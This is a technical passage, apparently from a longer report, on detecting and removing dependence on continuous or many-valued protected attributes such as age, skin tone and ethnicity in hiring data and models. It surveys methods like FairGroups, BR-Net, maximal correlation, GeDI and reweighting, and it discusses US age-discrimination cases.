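| Under 30; 30 to 49; 50 and over | 60%, 20%, 60% | 0.040 |
| Four bands | 60%, 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.040 |

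The cut at 40 is the worst possible choice, and a fourth band adds nothing to the best three.

To find the best cuts, FairGroups places a grid over the attribute, computes the outcome rate for every interval between two grid points, and tries every combination of intervals. The user must choose the number of bands. For ages 22 to 65 in one-year steps, there are 12,341 ways to make four bands, which a computer can check quickly.

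Shilova and colleagues also tried a faster method that uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group grid intervals with similar outcome rates. It yields proper bands only if the rate steadily rises or falls with the attribute. In the example, it would put the 25- and 55-year-olds in one group and everyone else in the other.

Weighting by size keeps the method from picking out tiny groups whose rates are extreme by chance, but it can also make the method pass over a small group that is treated very badly. A cut that isolates ten of the 1,000 applicants, with a rate 40 points below everyone else's, scores 0.0016, while a cut into equal halves whose rates differ by 10 points scores 0.0025.

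#### The experiments on skin tone

On 50,000 artificial records with five known bands, FairGroups recovered the bands almost exactly. In the main experiments, the continuous attribute was skin tone, which a proprietary algorithm estimated from photographs of faces. Shilova and colleagues trained a neural network on 84,602 photographs of women from the CelebA dataset to predict whether annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". They chose this label, which is known to be biased, only as an illustration.

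Studies often divide skin tones into dark and light at a lightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. With this cut, both groups' rates were close to the average, so the network seemed to treat them alike. The cut chosen by FairGroups revealed a clear disadvantage for darker skin, and the criterion rose from 0.045 to 0.079. (These figures are labelled as variances but are probably standard deviations. A variance of 0.045 between two groups would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, which does not fit two groups close to the average. As standard deviations, the figures imply gaps of at least 9 and 16 points.)

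Where the cuts fell mattered less with more groups. The six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, reached 0.078 on a related measure of skin tone, compared with 0.092 for the six best groups. But some of the Fitzpatrick groups contained so few people that their rates were too uncertain to compare.

In a test with two attributes, lightness and hue, the usual thresholds produced four groups, and only one was at a disadvantage. FairGroups also produced four groups, but two were at a disadvantage. One of these two had a rate about 20 points below average, while the corresponding group under the usual thresholds had looked normal.

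Shilova and colleagues then used the groups to correct the network's scores, by shifting each group's distribution of scores towards a common one. They measured the remaining dependence on skin tone by maximal correlation, which needs no groups:

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Maximal correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means | 78.3% | 0.065 |
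| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

The correction removed about a quarter of the measured dependence with the preset groups and more than two thirds with the best ones, for almost the same loss of accuracy in both cases. This is good evidence that the choice of cuts matters, but it concerns only a model's scores. The correction also requires knowing the skin tone of every new person.

#### Using the method on a table

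FairGroups needs a single outcome, and the best cuts for one outcome may be useless for another. In the applicants table, the cuts that expose a relation between age and zone may hide a relation between age and test score. The method therefore suits an employer checking a single shortlisting model better than an employer releasing an altered dataset for any use. For a released dataset, it is safer to train the encoder on as many bands as the number of records allows and to check the result with several sets of cuts.

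Cuts chosen from the data need checking on new records, as do interactions found by searching. Shilova and colleagues applied the six groups found on CelebA to 26,906 photographs from another dataset. The criterion there was 0.090, almost as high as the 0.093 for groups chosen on that second dataset. An employer who splits 1,000 applicants in two to run this check can expect much less stable results.

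### The legal threshold of 40

The US federal *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, protects only people aged 40 and over. It forbids employers to disadvantage them "because of such individual's age", but allows distinctions based on "reasonable factors other than age". Lawyers therefore ordinarily compare people aged 40 and over with younger people. As the applicants' postcode zones showed, that comparison can hide large differences.

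The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit confronted this problem in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). The company had dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009, and several of them, all over fifty, argued that the layoffs had disproportionately affected people of their age. The lower court held that the law does not allow a claim limited to people over fifty. The appeals court reversed that ruling, reasoning that the law bans discrimination by age rather than discrimination against people over forty as a group. If a policy favours workers in their forties, including them in the comparison "washes out the statistical evidence of a disparity". The court relied on a 1996 Supreme Court decision that a 56-year-old could sue even though his replacement was also over forty.

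*Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* (2017), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, lists contrary decisions by the appeals courts for the Second Circuit (1989), the Sixth (1991) and the Eighth (1999). This disagreement could decide a case about the applicants table. If the employer shortlisted only southerners, it would select 40% of the 55-year-olds and 67% of everyone younger. In the Third Circuit, the 55-year-olds could offer this gap as evidence. A court that only compares applicants under 40 with those 40 and over would find a selection rate of 60% in both groups.

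Allowing subgroups also increases the risk of false positives. Someone who runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 23% chance of at least one. The employees' statistician in *Karlo* had not corrected for this, and the appeals court told the lower court to consider whether his report was sound anyway. The appeals court also accepted that plaintiffs may use "more sophisticated statistical modeling" in place of subgroups, which allows for methods that don't use age bands.

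Independence from age is a stricter standard than this federal law. It protects a 25-year-old from losing out to a 45-year-old, which the law does not, and it makes no exception for reasonable factors related to age.

#### Mobley v. Workday

A pending case applies the threshold of 40 to hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminate against older applicants. In May 2025, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let him notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could join his age claim. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judge ruled that job applicants can sue over a policy's unequal effects by age, although two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.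 On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group, and a hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify age. The tools could still use proxies for age, such as years since graduation. Testing for this requires the applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained from it contain no ages.

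## Removing a continuous attribute without bands

Without bands, the adversary has to predict age as a number, which makes it a regressor. A regressor usually learns by minimising the squared error, the average of (true age − predicted age)². Unlike the cross-entropy for bands, this loss takes the order of ages into account. But replacing the classifier with a regressor creates two new problems. The encoder can raise the squared error without removing any information, and even a perfect regressor detects only differences in average age.

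### Why the squared error fails

Suppose everyone graduated at 22, and the adversary has learned to predict age perfectly by adding 22 to years since degree. If the encoder then adds 100 to everyone's years, every prediction is 100 years too high, and the squared error rises from 0 to 10,000. Adding a larger constant raises the error further, without limit. Yet the column still reveals age exactly as well as before, because a new adversary can subtract the constant before adding 22.

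A penalty for distorting the data may not prevent this. If the reconstruction loss is also in squared years, it and the adversary's loss both grow with the square of the shift. If the adversary's weight β is above 1, a larger shift then lowers the encoder's total loss, at least until the adversary adjusts to it.

Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, call this objective ill-posed. Their method, BR-Net (Bias-Resilient Neural Network), replaces the squared error with the squared correlation between the true values S and the predicted values Ŝ:

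adversary's loss = −corr²(S, Ŝ).

Adding 100 to every prediction, or doubling every prediction, leaves the correlation unchanged, so the encoder gains nothing by shifting the data. The squared correlation also stays between 0 and 1, so neither the encoder nor the adversary can make it grow without limit. Calculating it requires a group of records, so BR-Net computes it over each training batch. The result is noisy when batches are small. In a batch of 32 records, two unrelated variables have a squared correlation of about 0.03 on average.

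BR-Net alternates between training an encoder, a classifier for the outcome and an adversary. The adversary learns to raise the squared correlation, and the encoder learns to lower it. The method returns a representation and a classifier, not an altered dataset.

#### What a correlation of zero guarantees

Adeli and colleagues prove that the average of S is the same for every value of Z if and only if

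Cov(S, φ(Z)) = 0 for every function φ.

Zero covariance is enough because we can choose φ(Z) = E[S | Z], the average age of the people with record Z, which is also the best prediction of S under squared error. The covariance of this φ(Z) with S equals the variance of φ(Z), so if the covariance is zero, φ(Z) must be the same for every record.

The correlation in the loss is linear, but the adversary can first compute any non-linear function of the record. The theorem therefore also covers non-linear relations between the record and average age. However, it requires the adversary to find the best φ, which a small or badly trained network may not do.

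#### The brain scans

Adeli and colleagues tested BR-Net on brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 healthy people. The task was to detect HIV without relying on age, which is difficult because HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain and the patients were six years older on average. The researchers trained the adversary only on the healthy people, because ageing may be irregular in people with HIV.

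The last column of this table gives the squared distance correlation between the representation and age. Like HSIC, it is zero only under independence.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Dependence on age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 71.6% | 0.21 |
| Network also learns to predict age | 74.2% | 0.47 |
| Adversary with squared error | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Penalty on the correlation of predictions with age | 73.2% | 0.15 |
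| BR-Net | 74.2% | 0.05 |

The adversary with squared error lowered accuracy by seven points and left the dependence on age unchanged. BR-Net removed about three quarters of the dependence and detected HIV slightly better than the untreated network, which had probably learned partly to recognise older brains. However, the researchers used the whole dataset, including the scans they had trained on, to measure the dependence, and they did not train a new attacker to predict age.

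### The same average age, but different ages

Suppose an encoder reduces each applicant's record to a single value Z, with this result:

| Z | Applicants | Ages | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | all 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 500 | 250 aged 30, 250 aged 60 | 45 |

No regressor can predict age from Z better than by predicting 45 for everybody. The squared correlation is zero, which fully meets BR-Net's training goal. But the squared distance of age from 45 is 0 for everyone with Z = 0 and 225 for everyone with Z = 1, so it determines Z exactly. An employer who shortlists the applicants with Z = 0 selects every 45-year-old and nobody aged 30 or 60.

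This table satisfies mean independence,

E[S | Z = z] = E[S], for every z,

but not independence. For an attribute with two values, the two conditions are the same, because the average of a column of zeros and ones is the probability of a one. The problem therefore does not arise with sex. With age, two groups can have the same average and still consist of entirely different people.

Adeli and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of the attribute may still depend on the representation, but they also write that a yes-or-no prediction made from such a representation is "fully independent" of the attribute. The example above is a counterexample. The average age is the same for both values of Z, but the share of applicants with Z = 1 is 0% at age 45 and 100% at ages 30 and 60. The theorem is about the average age for each prediction, whereas the claim holds only if the average prediction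 is the same at every age.

A regressor would also fail to detect the link between postcode zone and age that a cut at age 40 missed. The northerners in that table were mostly 25 or 55 and the southerners mostly 35 or 45, but both groups had an average age of 40.

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji et al., 2020) makes the same point with a smooth distribution. The protected attribute follows a bell curve, and the record reveals its square but not its sign. If the curve is centred on zero, positive and negative values cancel out and a regressor can do no better than predict zero every time. If the centre is half a standard deviation away from zero, the highest correlation a regressor can achieve is between 0.34 and 0.61, according to the paper's formulas. In both cases, suitable transformations of the record and the attribute have a correlation of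 1.

Mean independence may still be a useful training goal because full independence is harder to reach. Adeli and colleagues also trained networks to recognise gender in 1,253 photographs of faces, with skin shade on a six-point scale as the protected attribute. They compared BR-Net with a method designed for full independence, using two networks and two measures of dependence. BR-Net's representation depended less on skin shade in three of the four comparisons. But BR-Net's lowest squared distance correlation was 0.12, so neither method came close to independence.

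### Maximal correlation

The example suggests a remedy, which is to let the adversary transform age as well as the record. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any pair of transformations can produce:

HGR(Z, S) = maximum over f and g of corr(f(Z), g(S)).

HGR stands for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces the idea to a 1935 paper by Hirschfeld. The maximal correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if Z and S are independent. In the example with ages 30, 45 and 60, f(Z) = Z and g(S) = (S − 45)² have a correlation of 1, so the maximal correlation is 1.

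For the postcode zones, the best g gives one value to the 25- and 55-year-olds and another to the 35- and 45-year-olds. Its correlation with living in the north is 0.41.

Maximal correlation also limits how unequal a shortlist can be, however someone later divides the ages. Let p be the share of applicants in an age group and q the share of all applicants whom the employer selects. Selection and membership of the group are both transformations, one of the record and one of age, so their correlation cannot exceed the maximum. It follows that the gap in selection rates between the group and everyone else is at most

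HGR × √(q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))).

A shortlist of all northerners has q = 0.4. For the group of 25- and 55-year-olds, p = 0.5, so the limit is 0.41 × 0.98 = 0.40, which is exactly the gap between their 60% selection rate and the others' 20%. The limit is looser for small groups, and with p = 0.05 it is more than twice as high.

### Estimating it with two networks

Nobody can try every pair of transformations. Grari and colleagues therefore let two neural networks search for a good pair. In their 2019 method, one network, f, receives a model's prediction and the other, g, receives the protected attribute. For each batch of records, the procedure is as follows:

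1. Compute the outputs of both networks.
2. Standardise each network's outputs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Multiply the two outputs for each record and average the products. This average is the correlation.
4. Change the weights of both networks to raise it.

The two networks together form the adversary, and the model is trained to lower the same average. Since the adversary receives only predictions, this version produces only a model.

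The 2020 version feeds f the whole representation instead. The encoder and predictor minimise

(prediction loss) + λ × (average of f(Z) × g(S)),

while f and g maximise the second term. Each side takes one step at a time. If g could only be linear, the best f would be the average of S for each record, up to scale, and the method would detect no more than a regressor does. All the additional power comes from letting g transform the attribute.

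Grari and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true maximal correlation if the networks are large enough and the number of records keeps growing. With limited networks and data, the estimate can be too low because the networks miss the best pair of transformations, or too high because they fit chance patterns in a small sample.

### Estimating it from densities

When the record and the attribute have only a few values each, there is an exact calculation. Make a table with one row for each record value and one column for each age, and enter

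P(z, s) / √(P(z) × P(s)).

The maximal correlation is the second-largest singular value of this table. The largest is always 1. For the two postcode zones and four ages, the table has two rows and therefore only two singular values. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is 1.167. The second singular value is therefore √(1.167 − 1) = 0.41, as before.

With more rows, the sum minus 1 also includes other singular values, so its square root can be higher than the maximal correlation. The square root is still a useful upper limit, because reducing it to zero guarantees independence. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, use such an upper limit as a penalty in training. This penalty can be computed on small batches and avoids what they call threshold effects.

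For ages and scores with many different values, a kernel density estimate replaces the counts. It spreads each applicant over a small area around their age and score instead of counting them at a single point. The analyst then evaluates the smoothed density on a grid and proceeds as above. The result depends on how widely each applicant is spread and how fine the grid is. The method works best for comparing age with a single output, because estimating a density over many columns takes far more data.

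Without smoothing, the estimate is too high. With two zones, 44 ages and 1,000 applicants, it would typically be about 0.21 even if zone and age were unrelated. An employer could mistake this for a moderate leak.

### Tests of the two-network method

Grari and colleagues first tested their 2020 method on artificial data with a yes-or-no outcome and a protected attribute that followed a bell curve. In one of the two outcome groups, the second of two columns varied with the sine of the attribute. Without the penalty, the maximal correlation between the representation and the attribute was 52%, and the model predicted the outcome with 79% accuracy. The adversary had learned the sine function without being given it. With the penalty, the correlation fell to 5% and the accuracy to 68%, and predictions depended almost only on the first column.

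They also tested it on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the attribute. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images, so a model that relied on colour would fail. Colour was represented by three continuous numbers, which g received together. In the hardest version, an ordinary model recognised 48% of the test digits, the 2019 method 57% and the 2020 method 73%. This suggests that an adversary that receives the representation can work much better than one that receives only the predictions.

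Grari and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own, on real data. They measured dependence with three estimators of maximal correlation: the two networks, the density-based estimator, and a faster one that applies random non-linear functions to both variables and finds the combinations with the highest correlation. The outcome is a yes-or-no label in COMPAS and a number in Communities and Crime, and the protected attribute is continuous in both.

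| Dataset and training | Performance | Two networks | Random functions | Density-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, no removal | 68.7% accuracy | 0.363 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| COMPAS, 2020 method | 60.2% accuracy | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Crime, no removal | 0.384 squared error | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| Crime, 2020 method | 0.783 squared error | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.087 |

On COMPAS, the 2020 method left little dependence according to all three estimators, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, from a starting point only 19 points above a coin toss. Using a regressor as the adversary gave worse results. With the predictions as the adversary's input, accuracy fell to 51.0% and the two-network estimate of dependence was still 0.116. With the representation as input, accuracy was 55.4% and the estimate was 0.118.

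The figures probably measure how much the predictions depend on the attribute, since several of the competing methods output only predictions. If so, the figures don't measure how much an attacker could learn about the attribute from the representation, which had 64 numbers per person.

#### When the estimators disagree

On the Crime data, the estimates of maximal correlation for the same model differ by a factor of four, from 0.087 to 0.369. If someone flagged the half of the communities with the highest predictions, a maximal correlation of 0.087 would limit the gap in flagging rates between communities above and below the median of the protected attribute to 9 percentage points. A value of 0.369 would allow a gap of up to 37 points.

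The ranking of the methods also changes with the estimator. Of the eight methods, one competing adversarial method had the lowest remaining dependence by the two networks' estimate (0.312) and the highest by the density-based estimate (0.290).

It isn't clear which estimator is right. In theory, an estimator that searches a limited set of transformations can miss dependence but not overstate it, which would favour the highest figure. But the test set held only about 400 communities, a fifth of the data, and flexible networks can find chance patterns in so few records. Grari and colleagues say that none of these measures is fully reliable. They added one that reintroduces bands by dividing the test records into 50 groups by the protected attribute and comparing the groups' average predictions. This measure fell from 0.353 to 0.043 on the Crime data, but it too detects only differences in averages.

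An employer should therefore not report a low value from the estimator that also served as the training penalty. It is safer to compute several estimates on new records and compare each with the values it takes when the ages are shuffled at random. Those values show how high the estimate gets by chance.

### Generalized Disparate Impact

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, raise three objections to maximal correlation.

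The first problem with maximal correlation is that it can be 1 in a finite sample even when the variables are unrelated. If the table recorded ages in days, so that no two applicants had the same age, a transformation could turn each age into that applicant's test score. Estimators avoid this by restricting the transformations, but then the result depends on technical details that are hard to interpret, such as the size of a network.

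The second objection is that maximal correlation responds to any kind of dependence. Suppose the average score is the same at every age but scores vary more among older applicants. Giuliani and colleagues argue that a harmless third factor may explain the wider spread, and that discrimination sometimes concerns only the average. Whether the spread matters depends on how the employer uses the score. If only applicants above a high cut-off get an interview, a larger share of older applicants will get one, and a test of averages would miss this.

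Finally, correlation does not depend on scale. It is perfect whether the predicted score falls by exactly one point or exactly a hundredth of a point for each year of age, although the disadvantage is a hundred times smaller in the second case. This is a good reason to report the size of the gap next to any correlation.

Their alternative, the Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), works by ordinary regression. The user chooses some functions of the protected attribute, such as its first k powers, and fits the output y to them:

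y ≈ constant + a₁s + a₂s² + … + a_k sᵏ.

The index is the sum of the absolute values of a₁ to a_k. With k = 1, it is the absolute value of the slope, |Cov(s, y) / Var(s)|. Computing the index doesn't involve a search over networks, so two analysts who choose the same k get the same answer.

For the shortlist that contained every 45-year-old and nobody aged 30 or 60, the slope with k = 1 is zero, so the index does not detect the dependence on age. With k = 2 the index is 1, because the selection rate is exactly 1 − u², where u is the distance from 45 in units of 15 years. GeDI can detect this dependence and BR-Net's adversary cannot, because GeDI predicts the output from age, while the adversary predicts age from the output. A yes-or-no decision is fully independent of age if its selection rate is the same at every age.

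However, the index depends on the units. With age in plain years, the same shortlist has coefficients of 0.4 and −0.004 and an index of about 0.40. Index values are therefore comparable only on the same scale.

Because the index is a sum of coefficients, the user can also limit each one separately. An employer might allow scores to rise steadily with age, up to a certain slope, but forbid any curve that favours or disadvantages people in the middle of the age range.

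Giuliani and colleagues tested such limits on Adult, with age as the attribute, and on the Crime data, with the percentage of Black residents. They used five powers and set the limit at a fifth of the slope in the original data. They could alter the outcomes in the data to meet the limit exactly, but trained models had more trouble. The next table gives the index on new records, where 1 is the value for the original data:

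| Dataset | No limit | With a limit | Performance, no limit | Performance, with a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 1.8–2.1 | 0.55–1.09 | R² 0.58–0.63 | R² 0.32–0.49 |
| Adult | 3.6–4.1 | 0.51–1.13 | accuracy 83–86% | accuracy 78–83% |

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. The models trained without a limit depended on the attribute more strongly than the data did. The limits greatly reduced this dependence, but even the best results were around half of the original value, not a fifth. Many of the models had met the limit on their training data, or come close, so the failure was mostly in generalising to new records. When the protected attribute was sex instead of age, the neural networks on Adult did stay within the limit.

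The method controls a model's outputs or rewrites the outcomes in the data. It leaves the other columns as they are, so an employer cannot use it to remove age from the applicants table.

### Projection in a kernel space

Iterative nullspace projection, the linear method that repeatedly removes the direction most useful to a classifier, also works with a regressor. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, apply it to the features of a kernel, so that it can remove non-linear relations too. They start from the table K of similarities between all pairs of applicants:

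1. Find a list of numbers for each applicant such that the inner product of two lists gives the similarity in K. With 1,000 applicants, each list has up to 1,000 numbers.
2. Run the projection on these lists for a chosen number of rounds, each time removing the direction that a regression uses to predict the protected attribute.
3. Compute a new table of similarities from the altered lists.

They also found a formula that computes each similarity table from the previous one without computing the lists, and it also works for new applicants. The output is a transformed similarity table. Any prediction method that relies only on similarities can use it, but nobody can read a test score from it.

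Because step 2 uses regression, the method has the same weakness as BR-Net. In the example with ages 30, 45 and 60, no function of Z helps to predict age, so the method finds no direction to remove. An attacker may also be able to recover the attribute by further transforming the kernel's features, as with the earlier kernel method kSAL.

Störck and colleagues tested the method on the Crime data and on two sets of census records from Montana, with age as the attribute. They judged it by the predictions of two regression methods, and the results were mixed:

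- On the Crime data, their better version was slightly ahead when the removal was light. When it was heavy, a neural network with Mary and colleagues' penalty and a kernel method based on HSIC both had lower maximal correlation.
- For predicting income, their better version gave the best balance of error and fairness.
- For predicting commuting time, most methods did no better than predicting the average for everyone, even with no removal at all. Only their better version did.

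On the income data, linear removal lowered the dependence on age at first. Then the dependence stopped falling while the prediction error kept growing, even with up to 200 rounds. The kernel version continued to reduce the dependence. Each round of the kernel version takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of records. That is about a billion operations for 1,000 applicants, which a laptop can manage, but a million times more for 100,000.

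### Reweighting the original records

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, leave every value unchanged and give each record a weight that determines how much it counts in training. For a person with attribute s and outcome y, the weight is

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

Suppose half of the applicants have a good work record, a tenth are around 55, and only 2% are in both groups. If age and work record were unrelated, 5% would be in both. Each applicant in both groups gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, and each applicant around 55 without a good work record gets 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625. In the weighted table, age and work record are independent.

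When an attribute is continuous, exact ages and outcomes may occur only once, so probabilities can't be estimated by counting matching records. Xi and Yu instead estimate them either from the number of records within a fixed distance or with a kernel density estimate. This avoids dividing the attribute into bands, but someone still has to choose the distance or the kernel width.

They aim for separation rather than demographic parity. Separation requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. They prove that the weights achieve this on the training data if the other columns are independent of the attribute once the outcome is known. This is a severe condition, because in the applicants table it would require years since degree to be independent of age among people with equally good work records.

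On the Crime data, with the percentage of Black residents as the attribute, Xi and Yu's measure of dependence fell from 0.205 to 0.011, while the model's R² fell from 0.63 to 0.53. The best of three other methods reduced dependence to 0.048 with an R² of 0.55, but Xi and Yu point out that none of the three was designed for separation.

The measure compares two linear regressions that predict the attribute, so it cannot detect a relation like the one between Z and the ages 30, 45 and 60. Its definition also seems to contain a mistake. The formula requires the true outcome in the second regression, but the description uses the model's prediction. If the software follows the description, the measure tests something other than separation.

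Reweighting cannot stop anyone from predicting age, because it leaves every applicant's record in the table unchanged. The weights affect only models trained with them. Reweighting is therefore useful to an employer who trains one model for one outcome, but not to one who has to hand over a table without information about age.

### Altered columns for a single outcome

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, do return altered columns, and their method accepts continuous attributes. It does not try to make the records independent of age. It looks for altered data on which a model that predicts one particular outcome has a low value of

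(prediction loss) + λ × HGR(prediction, S),

with limits on how far the columns and the outcome may move from the originals.

Their argument for this narrower goal starts from a simple inequality. For any function u,

HGR(u(Z), S) ≤ HGR(Z, S),

because every transformation of u(Z) is also a transformation of Z. Making whole records independent of age may therefore destroy information that the model could have used harmlessly. For example, years since degree may reveal age almost perfectly but hardly affect the prediction of job performance. Full removal would wipe out the column, while their method could leave most of it alone.

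Sohn and colleagues also prove that the improvement carries over, minus an allowance, to a new model that someone else trains on the altered data to predict the same outcome. The allowance grows with the difference between the new and original models' predictions and with the amount of change to the data. The proof assumes that the original model is flexible enough to imitate the new one and that small changes in a record cause only small changes in the predictions. They concede that decision trees may violate the second assumption.

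In an artificial example with a two-valued attribute, they compared their method with Feldman and colleagues' column-by-column repair and with an optimal transport repair. Their method balanced error and fairness better for three kinds of downstream model. It had an advantage because it could also rewrite the outcome, while the other two changed only the column. They warn that training on rewritten outcomes makes predictions of the real ones less accurate.

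This approach also carries a risk, because the inequality gives no guarantee in the other direction. If years since degree stays in the table, an analyst who predicts something else, such as the date of retirement, will still get a model that depends on age. The encoder also needs each new applicant's age in order to alter the record.

For an employer who wants a table that is safe for any use, the closest match is an autoencoder with Grari and colleagues' two networks as its adversary, with f reading the complete altered record. An HSIC penalty could replace the two networks, since it also accepts age as a number. None of these studies tried either combination on an altered table, so the employer would have to test how well it works.

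## Attributes with many categories, and several attributes at once

Like age, ethnicity can have many values, but they have no order. Suppose the 1,000 applicants belong to five ethnic groups, A to E, with 700, 200, 60, 30 and 10 members. An adversary that predicts a number is unsuitable because, with the groups coded 1 to 5, it would treat B as lying between A and C. The adversary has to be a classifier for K groups (here, K = 5) instead of two.

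### One classifier or several

The simplest choice is a single network with K outputs, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which describes a model for prioritising flood aid in Bangladesh, uses an adversary of this kind. Its loss is

−(1/N) × Σ Σ s_ik × log q_ik,

where the sums run over all N records i and all K groups k. Here q_ik is the probability that the adversary gives to group k for record i, and s_ik is 1 for the record's true group and 0 for the others. This is the same cross-entropy as with two groups. If the altered records are independent of ethnicity, no adversary can get its average loss below 0.892 in the applicants table. (An adversary that is always wrong gives away less than it does with two groups, because a wrong answer still leaves four possibilities.)

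The employer could also train one yes-or-no classifier per group ("is this applicant in group E?") or one per pair of groups. In theory, all three designs can detect any dependence. The records are independent of ethnicity exactly when each group's share is the same for every altered record, and also exactly when any two groups have the same distribution of records. The designs differ in what they cost:

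| Adversary | Networks for 5 groups | Networks for 127 groups | Hardest task with 5 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One K-way classifier | 1 | 1 | all 5 groups at once |
| One per group | 5 | 127 | 10 applicants against 990 |
| One per pair | 10 | 8,001 | 10 applicants against 30 |

The K-way classifier takes little compute, but the large groups dominate its single loss. Separate classifiers let the employer weight and inspect each group's loss. However, the encoder must then be trained against several adversaries at once, and a change that makes one group harder to predict may make another easier to predict.

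With pairs, comparing each of the other four groups with A is enough in principle and takes only four classifiers, because groups that all match A also match one another. But if the matches are imperfect, the differences can add up. If D and E each have a total variation distance of 0.1 from A, they can be as far as 0.2 from each other.

Matching every group to one fixed distribution avoids both comparing groups in pairs and training an adversary. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, train an encoder so that each group's representations follow the same target, such as a uniform distribution on a sphere. The penalty is the average distance from the target, with each group weighted equally whatever its size. They prove that a perfect match in every group makes the representation independent of the attribute, but in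 practice they fell well short of independence. On images of digits with two background colours, a new classifier still recovered the colour with 74% accuracy, down from 100%, where guessing gives 50%.

They also tested the method on artificial images of engraved metal plates, where the attribute was the code on the plate, with 2^64 possible values. The task was to tell apart different engravings of the same code. With only two engravings per code in the training data, the method raised the retrieval score from 78% to 91%. This is encouraging for attributes with many small groups, but the score measures how much useful detail remains, not whether someone can still predict the code.

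### Why accuracy hides small groups

Suppose all ten members of group E live in a postcode zone where nobody else lives, and nothing else in the table reveals ethnicity. An attacker that answers "E" for this zone and "A" for everyone else is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for always answering "A". An employer who reports only these two figures will seem to have removed ethnicity almost completely, yet anyone with the table can still identify every member of group E. A shortlisting rule that excludes the zone would reject all ten of them and nobody else.

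Other measures show the leak more clearly:

| Measure | No leakage | Group E fully exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 20% | 40% |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 0.892 | 0.836 |
| Lowest cross-entropy, groups weighted equally | 1.609 | 1.109 |

Balanced accuracy is the share of each group that the attacker identifies correctly, averaged over the groups. For two groups, it equals 1 − BER. For K groups, its chance level is 1/K, because an attacker that ignores the record can identify more of one group only by identifying fewer of the others.

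But balanced accuracy also becomes less sensitive as the number of groups grows. With 127 groups, fully exposing one of them raises it only from 0.8% to 1.6%. The employer should therefore also measure the leakage for each group k separately:

P(attacker answers k | in group k) − P(attacker answers k | not in group k).

This is Zhao and colleagues' measure of an adversary's advantage, applied to one group against the rest. The second term is needed because an attacker who answers "E" for all 1,000 applicants identifies every member of E. In the example, leakage is 100 percentage points for group E, 3 points for A and zero for the other three. As with two groups, the gap in selection rates between a group and everyone else cannot exceed the highest leakage any attacker can achieve for that group.

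#### How noisy the figures are

Figures for small groups are unreliable. Suppose the employer sets aside 300 applicants for testing, with the same mix of groups, and the attacker guesses each group equally often:

| Group | Applicants tested | Typical chance error in the share identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 210 | 3 points |
| B | 60 | 5 points |
| C | 18 | 9 points |
| D | 9 | 13 points |
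| E | 3 | 23 points |

The balanced accuracy then has a typical error of about 6 points, and nearly two thirds of its variance comes from the three people in group E. A reassuring result for this group is also weak evidence, because an attacker that can identify 63% of such people will still miss all three about one time in twenty.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data by dividing the table into, say, ten parts and testing each part with an attacker trained on the other nine. All ten members of group E then serve as test cases. If the attacker identifies none of them, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. No statistical method can rule out a moderate leak for a group of ten.

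### Giving small groups more weight

Small groups also cause problems during training. If the employer updates the networks on random batches of 32 applicants, 72% of the batches contain nobody from group E, so the adversary learns nothing about that group from most updates.

Reweighting gives every record in a group the weight 1 / (K × the group's share). Each member of A gets a weight of 0.29 and each member of E a weight of 20, so all five groups contribute equally to the loss. Hiding the zone in the example then raises the best adversary's loss by 0.500 instead of 0.056, so training pushes the encoder much harder to hide it. Reweighting also fixes a problem with Roy and Boddeti's training goal. The goal pushes the adversary towards equal probabilities for all groups, which becomes the right target when the groups count equally.

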